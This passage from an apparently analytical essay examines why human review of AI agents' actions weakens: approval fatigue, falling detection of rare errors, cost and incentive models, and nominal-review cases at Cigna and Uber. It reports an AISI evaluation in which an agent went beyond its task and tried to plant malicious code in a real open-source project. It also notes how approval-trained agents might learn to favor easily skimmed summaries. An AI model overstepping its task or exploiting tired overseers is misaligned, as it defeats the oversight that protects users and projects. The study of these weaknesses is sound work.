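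The longer delays are also inconclusive, because they include the time a pull request spent waiting. A reviewer could have taken ten hours to open it and one minute to read it. The delays are consistent with a growing backlog, but if a backlog pushed people to approve, reviews that took longer should have been more likely to end in approval, and they were not reliably so.

Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that agents simply improved over the year. But experience and date are hard to separate, since a person's tenth review always comes after their first. People may also learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them. Experienced reviewers would then see better code, and their higher approval rate would be justified.

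The study's biggest gap, which its authors acknowledge, is that it has no measure of code quality. If the share of acceptable pull requests had risen from 27.9% to 42.4%, a perfect reviewer would have produced the approval rates in the table. To find out whether reviewers were missing more defects, researchers would need to count those later found in code that each reviewer approved early and late in their experience. The study shows that reviewers' behavior changed over months, which laboratory experiments can rarely show, but it does not show that their detection rate fell.

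### Code that nobody else reviewed

Yu and colleagues could count only the reviews that took place, so a reviewer who stopped reviewing agents' code altogether would drop out of their data. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how common unreviewed code is. It covers 230 pull requests by agents that were merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, into public projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. Of these pull requests, 44.3% showed no human reviewer other than the author.

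The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, another coding agent. These differences may reflect how people use the agents more than how much they trust them. Some agents submit work through the developer's own account, and a developer who reads the code before submitting it does not count as a reviewer. The 44.3% therefore includes both code that one person read carefully and code that nobody read.

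The sample is small, leaves out private projects and covers a single month, so it can't show whether unreviewed merges are becoming more common. But it does show that review can weaken without a rise in the approval rate, because many of the projects accept agents' code without asking a second person to review it.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that when people review agents, "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities that review requires. They extend Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to judgment, saying that people who rely on AI get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and doubting what they read.

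The user of an AI agent wants the task finished but also has to decide whether to stop the agent. A developer who rejects a command delays their own work, so they have a reason to approve it even when they are alert and know what to look for. Airport screeners don't have this conflict, because they don't miss a flight when they search a bag.

Much of the evidence that people lose ability concerns AI use in general rather than reviewing. It includes a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Approving an agent's commands may have similar effects, but nobody has shown this by testing the same reviewers before and after months of the work. Reviewing code can also teach people. The evidence that reviewers pay less attention is stronger than the evidence that they become less able to judge what they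 see.

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This reply is reasonable but untested, and some habits could carry over from one version of an agent to the next.

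They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because explanations take attention to read and can make people trust a system too much. The practitioner survey partly supports them, since 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58% wanted lasting records of what agents had done, so people may value information they can consult when something goes wrong, even if they don't read it at the time.

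The most original part of their argument is that approval fatigue could affect how agents are trained. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it to get more of them. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will favor such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

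The trial figures suggest that a user's approval may be weak evidence that a command is safe. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. An agent trained on such approvals would learn very little about avoiding danger, and anything else that made people click "approve" could easily influence it more.

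### Sending more actions to a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions could let more errors through. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and a filter picks out the 100 most suspicious, which include 18 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of those 18 stops 12.6 errors on average. Sending the reviewer all 1,000 actions adds only two more errors to find, so the reviewer will catch fewer in total if the extra work lowers the detection rate below 63%. At 30%, the reviewer would catch six.

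This depends on having a good filter. If the filter picked 100 actions at random, they would contain about two errors, and the reviewer would stop only one or two. The organisation would do better to send the reviewer every action, even though the reviewer would then catch only 30% of the errors.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take to study what share should go to a reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes for a certain number of reviews, then gets worse with each one until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. Under this assumption, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer rather than all of them, depending on how many the reviewer could handle before tiring.

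No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The percentages also don't apply to a reliable agent, because Turan had labeled about two-thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. The general point still holds if real reviewers tire enough. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial comes closest to measuring that fatigue, though it also suggests that real reviewers start far below the perfect detection that Turan assumed.

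### A harmful change that people stopped

Human review sometimes stops harmful actions by agents. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was evaluating how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond its task and tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code.

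SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas helped the maintainer by reading the proposed change and warning that it was malicious. The student began to doubt his conclusion during the discussion that followed. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

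AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Neither this one success in catching such a change nor the public reports of damaged files can show how often reviewers fail. Also, unlike a developer answering prompts, the student was looking at a single change, had no task of his own waiting on it, and had time to test what the code did.

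## What a reviewer adds as errors become rarer

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they also have fewer errors to miss. Let *p* be the share of actions that are errors and *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Safety depends on the share of all actions that are uncaught errors, *p*(1 − *h*). The reviewer's contribution is the share of all actions that are caught errors, *p* × *h*.

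The experiment that established the low-prevalence effect shows how far apart these quantities can move:

| Share of cases with a target (*p*) | Share of targets missed (1 − *h*) | Caught, as a share of all cases | Escaped, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

When targets were rarer, people missed more than four times as large a share of them, but targets escaped in over 90% fewer cases. Searching also prevented far fewer escapes at the lower target rate, reducing them from 1% of cases to 0.3%.

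### When a better system lets more errors through

Escaped errors rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate halves, the miss rate has to more than double.

For gradual changes, write the detection rate as *h*(*p*), because it depends on the error rate, and its slope as *h*′(*p*). The slope of *p*(1 − *h*(*p*)) is then 1 − *h*(*p*) − *p* × *h*′(*p*). A fall in *p* raises escaped errors when that slope is negative, which means when

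*p* × *h*′(*p*) > 1 − *h*(*p*)

If a system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.3% while its reviewer's detection rate falls from 93% to 70%, undetected errors rise from 0.07% to 0.09% of actions. The system is then less safe even though it makes fewer errors.

The number of escaped errors can't keep rising for long as errors become rarer, because a reviewer can miss at most 100% of them. Once the error rate in the example drops below 0.07%, fewer errors escape than at the start even if the reviewer catches none. For the same reason, a reviewer who already misses most errors can't let many more through by getting worse. The testers in Anthropic's trial missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so if the share of dangerous commands fell by more than 14%, fewer would get through even if testers stopped reading altogether.

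The danger is therefore greatest when reviewers are good and the system improves moderately. The phone game about airport security suggested that detection follows the logarithm of an item's frequency, so that each tenfold fall in frequency costs about the same number of percentage points. Suppose it costs 30 points, starting from 95%:

| Error rate | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
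| 1% | 95% | 0.050% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 0.070% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 0.035% |
| 0.01% | 35% | 0.007% |

Halving the error rate makes this system less safe, while cutting it to a tenth makes it safer.

Real examples of total misses rising as errors become rarer are hard to find. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment where participants could not correct their responses, missed targets fell from 5% of displays to 1.9% and then 0.6% as targets became rarer. In the phone game, players missed the rarest items about nine times as often as the common ones, but the rarest items were at least seven times rarer, and probably more on average, so they may not have led to more misses in total. In the 1993 flight simulation, total misses did rise with reliability, but the systems compared also differed in consistency.

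Perhaps more commonly, harm grows because people use a better system more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate through better screening but receives three times as many applications, so it approves 50% more harmful ones in total. If an agent likewise took three times as many actions with half the error rate, and its reviewer's miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, 2.25 times as many errors would get through.

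### The break-even error rate

Review also costs money. If an escaped error causes an average loss of *L* and one review costs *c*, review pays when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

If a missed error loses $10,000 and reviewing an action costs $5, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth the cost as long as the system makes more than one error in 1,600 actions. A reviewer who catches 20% is worth it only above one error in 400. As reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, review stops being worth the cost while the system is still fairly unreliable.

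Between those two rates, an organisation needs to know its reviewer's detection rate to tell whether the review is worth paying for. At one error in 800 actions, a company that believes the detection rate is 80% will think each $5 review saves $10. If the rate is really 20%, each review saves only $2.50. The company would do better to restore detection or stop paying for the review, but it has no reason to do either if it counts only approvals and rejections.

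The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting sound work. If the reviewer rejects 2% of sound actions and each rejection costs $50 in delays, that adds about $1 to the cost of every review. The break-even rate at 80% detection then rises to about one error in 1,300.

It also treats *L* as fixed. Engineers may first fix the common errors that cause small losses, so the errors that remain could cause larger ones. If the average loss grew tenfold while the error rate fell tenfold, review would be worth as much as before, as long as the reviewer could still recognize the errors. An organisation that looks only at the falling error rate could stop reviewing too early.

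A reviewer who works behind an automated check helps only by catching errors that the check misses. Of 1,053 commands in Anthropic's trial, people caught six that the check missed, an additional detection rate of about 0.6%. At $5 a review and $10,000 an error, reviewing every command on top of the check would pay only if more than one command in 11 were dangerous. Reading a prompt costs much less than $5, but even at ten cents, the break-even rate would be about one in 570, which is still high.

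*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI model acting as a reviewer responds to this kind of calculation. The model checked figures taken from companies' financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saved time overall only when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated rate rose, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. Unlike the model, which was given the error rate, human reviewers have to estimate it, and they also get tired.

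### Whether reviewing less is sensible

If a review isn't always worth doing, then a person who checks a reliable system less often may be making good use of their time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency. Someone with several things to monitor can't watch all of them continuously, so they will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule. To show that a person was complacent, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that, rather than just count missed failures.

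*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts such a comparison for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In the model, the best checking strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation lost more by departing from that strategy than others did, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the article treats as evidence that complacency was not the cause.

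Reliability made no difference to the best strategy, even though under the break-even formula a check is worth less as errors become rarer. One possible reason is that glancing at a gauge takes so little time that it is worthwhile at every reliability level in the experiment. Reading 300 lines of an agent's code takes far longer, so the case for skipping some of it is stronger.

Even a reviewer who weighs costs perfectly can let more errors through as a system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, illustrate their theory of reviewers' pay with a person whose detection rate equals their effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whose cost of effort rises with its square. Suppose that this person bears the full $10,000 loss from each escaped error, and that catching every error would take $50 worth of effort per action. They minimise their total cost by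 choosing a detection rate of 100 × *p*:

| Error rate | Chosen detection rate | Escaped errors | Loss per action | Effort per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% | $9 | $0.50 | $9.50 |

When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, escaped errors rise from none to one in every 400 actions. The reviewer is still better off, because the effort they save outweighs their losses from errors. So a rise in escaped errors doesn't prove that anyone is checking too little.

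This defence assumes that the reviewer bears the losses from errors, but often someone else does. When an agent deletes branches from a shared server, colleagues lose their work. A driver who looks away endangers pedestrians as well as themselves. If the reviewer in the table bore only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss, they would catch 10% of errors when the error rate was 1%. They would save $49.50 worth of effort per action, while escaped errors would cost an average of $90 per action across everyone affected, including the reviewer.

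Before checking less, a reviewer also needs evidence that errors have become rare enough to justify it, and most people collect too little. If a reviewer who would catch every error checks *n* actions and finds none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. That reviewer would need about 4,800 clean checks to conclude that the rate is below one in 1,600. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors would need about 24,000. By then, the developer may well have replaced the model with a version that makes different errors.

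People probably relax long before they have that much evidence, as the 1993 flight simulation suggests. Moray and Inagaki are right that missed failures alone don't prove a reviewer was complacent, but a few dozen correct actions are not enough to show that relaxing is optimal.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

An organisation that bears the loss from errors could pay reviewers to be careful, but it usually can't observe how carefully they read. It can see whether the final work is right, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that paying reviewers for that result becomes extremely expensive as AI improves. They call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

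Suppose careful reading costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort per action and raises error detection from 20% to 80%. The company offers a bonus for every action that turns out to be correct. Most actions are correct whatever the reviewer does, so careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 0.6 × *p*, where *p* is the share of actions that are wrong before review. The bonus would have to be at least $167 per action to justify the effort when *p* is 1%, and $1,667 when *p* is 0.1%, and the company would pay it for almost every action.

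Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate pay schedules may slow this growth but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Checking a random sample of the work doesn't help, because errors are just as rare in the sample. A bonus for catching deliberately planted errors does help, because the organisation decides how many to plant.

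The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that their pay for a task can't be negative. Neither assumption fits every job. A radiologist who misses a cancer may face a lawsuit, and many people would be ashamed to approve something dangerous. Fear of a lawsuit or shame could sustain some effort without a huge bonus, but both also depend on someone finding the error and tracing it to the reviewer.

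According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational organisation may respond by delaying adoption of better AI, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. For a given overall error rate, that should make review cheaper, because the cases people examine would contain more errors.

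### When a firm might prefer a less reliable AI

Bainbridge rejected the idea of making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows when a firm might still choose a less reliable AI than it could have.

In one model, a person and an AI both look for a good project. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability *E*, without effort. The person has to make an effort, and may prefer a different project from the firm's. When the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the person less reason to try.

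In the simplest version, the person's chance of success is 1 − *E*, where *E* is the AI's chance of success. Suppose the person's favorite project is worth 80% as much to the firm as the best one. With no AI, the person always succeeds and the firm gets 80% of the maximum. An AI that succeeds half the time halves the person's effort, and the firm gets only 70%. The AI helps the firm only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

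Athey and colleagues find that a better AI is always preferable if the person's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the person's aims differ so much from the firm's that their effort is worth little. A firm would also use a perfect AI if it had one. In the 80% example, every improvement helps the firm once the AI succeeds more than 37.5% of the time, so the firm would have no reason to weaken one that was right 99% of the time.

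However, that threshold depends on the stakes. In the earlier table, errors were so expensive that the reviewer still worked hard when the system was 99% reliable, and improving it further let more errors through. The two calculations have the same structure, and in both, the result depends on the person doing very well when they try. If the person in the simplest version could succeed only half the time without the AI, better AI would always help the firm.

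### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar theory on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicant's mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

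Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the instructions told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the next 32 counted. After excluding 19 people who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua found the following, with adjustments for the recruiters' characteristics:

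| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

A less accurate AI seemed to make recruiters take more time. Those whose AI was 75% accurate clearly spent much longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, but the number of times they clicked to reveal more information did not differ reliably.

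The effect on their decisions is much less certain. According to the abstract, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 according to how confident the recruiter was and whether they were right. On that measure, recruiters averaged about 7.4 with the weaker AI and 7.2 with the better one, a gap that chance would produce about 5% or 6% of the time. He registered both measures in advance.

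Accuracy combines escaped errors with false rejections, but each can be estimated separately from the table. With the 85% AI, recruiters would have caught about 52% of its errors and wrongly overridden 22% of its correct recommendations. With the 75% AI, they would have caught about 95% and wrongly overridden 31%. Escaped errors would then be about 7% of decisions with the better AI and 1% with the weaker one, which is the reversal that the escaped-error condition describes.

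But this estimate is fragile. If the weaker AI had been right on 78% of the applications instead of 75%, recruiters would have had to catch more than 100% of its errors to produce these results. The 53% is also surprisingly low, because people who ignored the AI and were right 72% of the time would agree with it in about 61% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. So the experiment suggests a reversal in escaped errors but can't establish one.

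Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures, concluding that a firm should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Even recruiters whose AI was always right overrode about 15% of its recommendations, although the instructions had told them that it was almost never wrong.

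Dell'Acqua's theory also assumes that a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI, so effort could improve decisions less in the experiment than in the theory. A better test would use reviewers who can recognize nearly every error when they look carefully.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people responded more to the words than to the numbers. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

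### Newer evidence on effort

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the recruiter experiment. The closest recent evidence is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants made less effort when the AI's prediction had high confidence, which supports the idea that good AI discourages effort. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment.

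The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the gain from dividing the cases. The policy reserves human review for cases where *p* is high. It depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because nobody would review its confident errors.

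Recent theoretical papers differ on whether better AI can hurt when people understand it correctly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who divides effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always raises total output. If the worker overestimates it, they withdraw effort too quickly, and output can fall over some range as the AI improves. If they underestimate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

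Athey and colleagues find a decline even though the person in their model knows exactly how good the AI is. Their result probably differs from Qi and Wang's because of how people use the effort they save. Qi and Wang's worker spends it on more projects, which benefits the organisation, while the person in Athey and colleagues' model works less and the firm gets nothing in return.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) identifies two other features that can make more AI assistance reduce productivity in a model where people choose their own effort: skill that develops or fades depending on how people work, and unreliability in the AI. If skill fades, cutting back on review could be sensible this month but harmful next year, because the reviewer would recognize fewer errors when the organisation next needed a careful check. A break-even calculation based only on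 today's detection rate would leave out that later harm.

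## Reviews that continue on paper after they stop working

An organisation needs to know its reviewers' detection rate, *h*, to judge whether a review is still worthwhile. It usually has only a log of who approved what and when, which can look the same whether or not the reviewers read what they approve.

### What an approval rate can hide

Reviewers approve the sound actions they don't mistakenly reject and the errors they miss. If *p* is the error rate and *f* is the share of sound actions rejected, the approval rate is

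(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*)

The table applies this to four reviewers who each see 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong:

| Errors caught (*h*) | Sound actions rejected (*f*) | Approval rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 2.4% | 97.0% | 40 |
| 3% | 3% | 97.0% | 97 |
| 0% | 3% | 97.0% | 100 |

A reviewer who catches 3% of errors could be rejecting actions at random. Another might object to the style of an agent's code but catch no errors because they never notice what the code does.

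As a system improves, its approval rate becomes a weaker sign of whether reviewers are catching errors. If a reviewer who caught every error starts to catch none, but still rejects the same share of sound actions, the approval rate rises by exactly the system's error rate. When 0.1% of actions are errors and the reviewer rejects 2% of sound ones, the approval rate goes from 97.9% to 98.0%. Even an organisation that knew the old rate exactly would need about 78,000 actions before that rise reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At 100 actions a day, that takes more than two years, and a small change in the share of sound actions rejected could produce or cancel the same rise.

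An approval rate can prove that a review is poor when reviewers reject fewer actions than the system gets wrong. Reviewers can't catch more errors than they reject actions, so the share of errors they catch, *h*, is at most the rejection rate divided by the error rate, *p*. If 10% of a system's actions are wrong and its reviewer rejects 3%, the reviewer catches at most 30% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 3% could be catching any share of the errors, from none to all.

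A reviewer who stops reading altogether will probably stop rejecting sound work too, so their approval rate will climb towards 100%. That climb is easier to notice, but a better system can cause a similar one, so the rise in Claude Code's approval rate is ambiguous.

### Review times and override counts

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, by researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each case, how often reviewers escalate cases or override the system, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Only the last of these measures estimates *h* directly.

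Very short review times are good evidence of neglect, because nobody can read a medical file in one second. A long review time doesn't reliably show that the reviewer paid attention, since a case can sit open on a screen while they do something else. Averages can also hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 99 cases and 201 seconds on the next averages three seconds per case. Reviewers also legitimately get faster as they learn where to look.

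An override count includes mistaken overrides. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study sometimes overrode even an AI that was always right, so overrides can be common when there are no errors to catch. If managers demanded a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by overriding decisions at random.

### How long a lapse can last

The organisation may also learn of a lapse when missed errors cause harm. If a system takes *N* actions a day and its reviewer catches nothing, an error gets through every 1/(*pN*) days on average. At 100 actions a day and a *p* of 0.1%, that is one error every ten days, and the chance of a month without any is about 5%.

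One escaped error is weak evidence that a review has stopped working, because good reviewers miss some too. Suppose a system makes an error about every 10 days and its reviewer used to catch 80% of them, so one escaped about every 50 days. Once the reviewer catches none, four will escape in about 40 days. A reviewer who still caught 80% would let that many through in 40 days less than 1% of the time, so four escapes would give the organisation good reason to suspect a lapse. This assumes that every escaped error is discovered. If only one in ten is, the same evidence takes about 400 days to accumulate.

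If the system becomes ten times more reliable, the wait grows to about 4,000 days, or 11 years. About 40 errors still escape before the organisation has its evidence, because it needs four visible errors and sees only one in ten. A more reliable system does less harm per day, but a lapse in its review can do just as much harm before anyone notices.

The system may also change during the lapse. If a new model raised *p* to 2%, two errors a day would get through a review that managers still believed was working.

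### Cigna's bulk denials

Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

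Cigna compiled a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular conditions. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the process let its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

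By Muney's account, cost was the main reason for the system. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. The expense of a real review had protected patients with small claims, and signing denials in bulk removed that protection. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that the change would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

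Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, which gave them a reason to work quickly. Heavy workload doesn't explain much, because Cigna had designed the process to take almost no time.

Confidence in the list may have contributed, since Muney said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But no published figure shows how often the list was wrong. About 80% of certain denials are overturned, according to a later ProPublica article, but those were refusals to authorise procedures in advance, not PxDx denials. The former employees' accounts give no sign that careful review had gradually declined, and the doctors' part seems to have been nominal from the start.

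Appeals could have exposed errors, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If wrongly denied patients appealed no more often than others, 19 in 20 wrong denials would have gone unchallenged. One patient, himself a doctor, got an independent reviewer to overturn the denial of his claim for a $350 blood test seven months after the test.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. One of them says he learned about PxDx from the news report, about five years after Cigna denied his claim, although his denial letter had indicated its use. The judge reasoned in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He found that the complaint adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only licensed health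 professionals to make such denials.

At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so this is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx. In August 2026, lawyers for both sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

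### Uber's fraud reviews

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A company can argue that the rule does not cover a decision because a person took part in it.

Uber made that argument before a court in Amsterdam when four drivers challenged the loss of their accounts. Its software flagged possible fraud, and Uber said its risk team deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, the court accepted this as human intervention because the employees made the final decision.

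In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers), so the decisions counted as solely automated.

The appeal court's reasoning was mostly about the evidence for human review. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and spoken to them before deciding whether to make it permanent. The appeal court wanted evidence that staff did more than confirm what the software had flagged, whereas the first court had asked whether people took part.

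Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court found that the reviews were only symbolic. WageIndicator's account suggests a narrower finding, that Uber had failed to prove the reviews were more than symbolic. Uber's staff may have read the files carefully without keeping a record that could show it.

The value of requiring two people to agree depends on whether they judge separately. If each independently recognizes 30% of wrongful deactivations, at least one of them will object to 51%, but if one simply follows the other, the pair will stop only 30%. In both cases, the file would contain two signatures for every completed deactivation.

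These accounts of the rulings omit how accurate the software was, how many cases each employee handled and how often employees disagreed with it. It is therefore unclear from them whether trust in the software, workload or incentives was to blame, or whether the reviews had ever been better. BDK Advokati, a law firm, concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Both are necessary, but a reviewer who has them can still approve everything.

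In a newer case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority found that no person had taken part when the company temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently deactivated them over low ratings. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000, as its French counterpart, CNIL, announced in August 2026 in *Automated decisions* (2026).

The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The company will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. French drivers first complained in 2020 and waited six years for this decision, even though it concerned the complete absence of a reviewer. A review that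 exists but catches nothing should be harder to expose.

The Cigna and Uber cases show that a review can continue in name only for years. Neither is a documented example of careful review that faded because a system became more reliable, and cost and legal convenience can lead to nominal review without any improvement in the system.

### Why organisations keep reviews that catch little

If the law requires a person to take part but nobody measures what that person catches, a nominal review is the easiest way to appear to comply. It takes little staff time, at 1.2 seconds a case. A review can lapse into a formality without anyone deciding that it should, but removing it requires someone to make a decision and perhaps defend it to a regulator.

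A reviewer also gives the organisation someone to hold responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI system can't be punished or made to answer for its actions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its operator.

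A developer who approves a destructive command is exposed to blame. The log shows the approval, and an investigator may give little weight to the hundreds of earlier harmless prompts or to how little this one explained.

But the reviewer doesn't always take all the blame. ProPublica named three of the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, yet the patients sued the company. The Dutch authorities likewise pursued Uber, not its risk team in Kraków. The risk Elish describes may arise more often in accidents with one obvious operator than in thousands of similar decisions made under a company policy. To reduce it, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deciding in advance who is accountable, and this could be the system's owner instead of the last person to handle a case.

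An organisation can have good reasons to keep a reviewer who catches few errors. The reviewer might be able to stop the system in an emergency, for example, or hear an appeal from someone it has harmed. But an organisation that keeps a reviewer for these reasons shouldn't count on the same person to catch routine errors.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that the Act covers the ability to intervene and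 to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

These provisions describe what an overseer must be able to do but set no minimum detection rate. A company could therefore supply a clear interface, a working stop button and training on automation bias, and its overseers could still miss most errors.

Awareness is a particularly weak safeguard, since people don't notice their own habituation and Kunar and Watson's strong warning did not reduce misses when masses were rare. Training could also make an overseer easier to blame, because the company could say it had told them about the risk.

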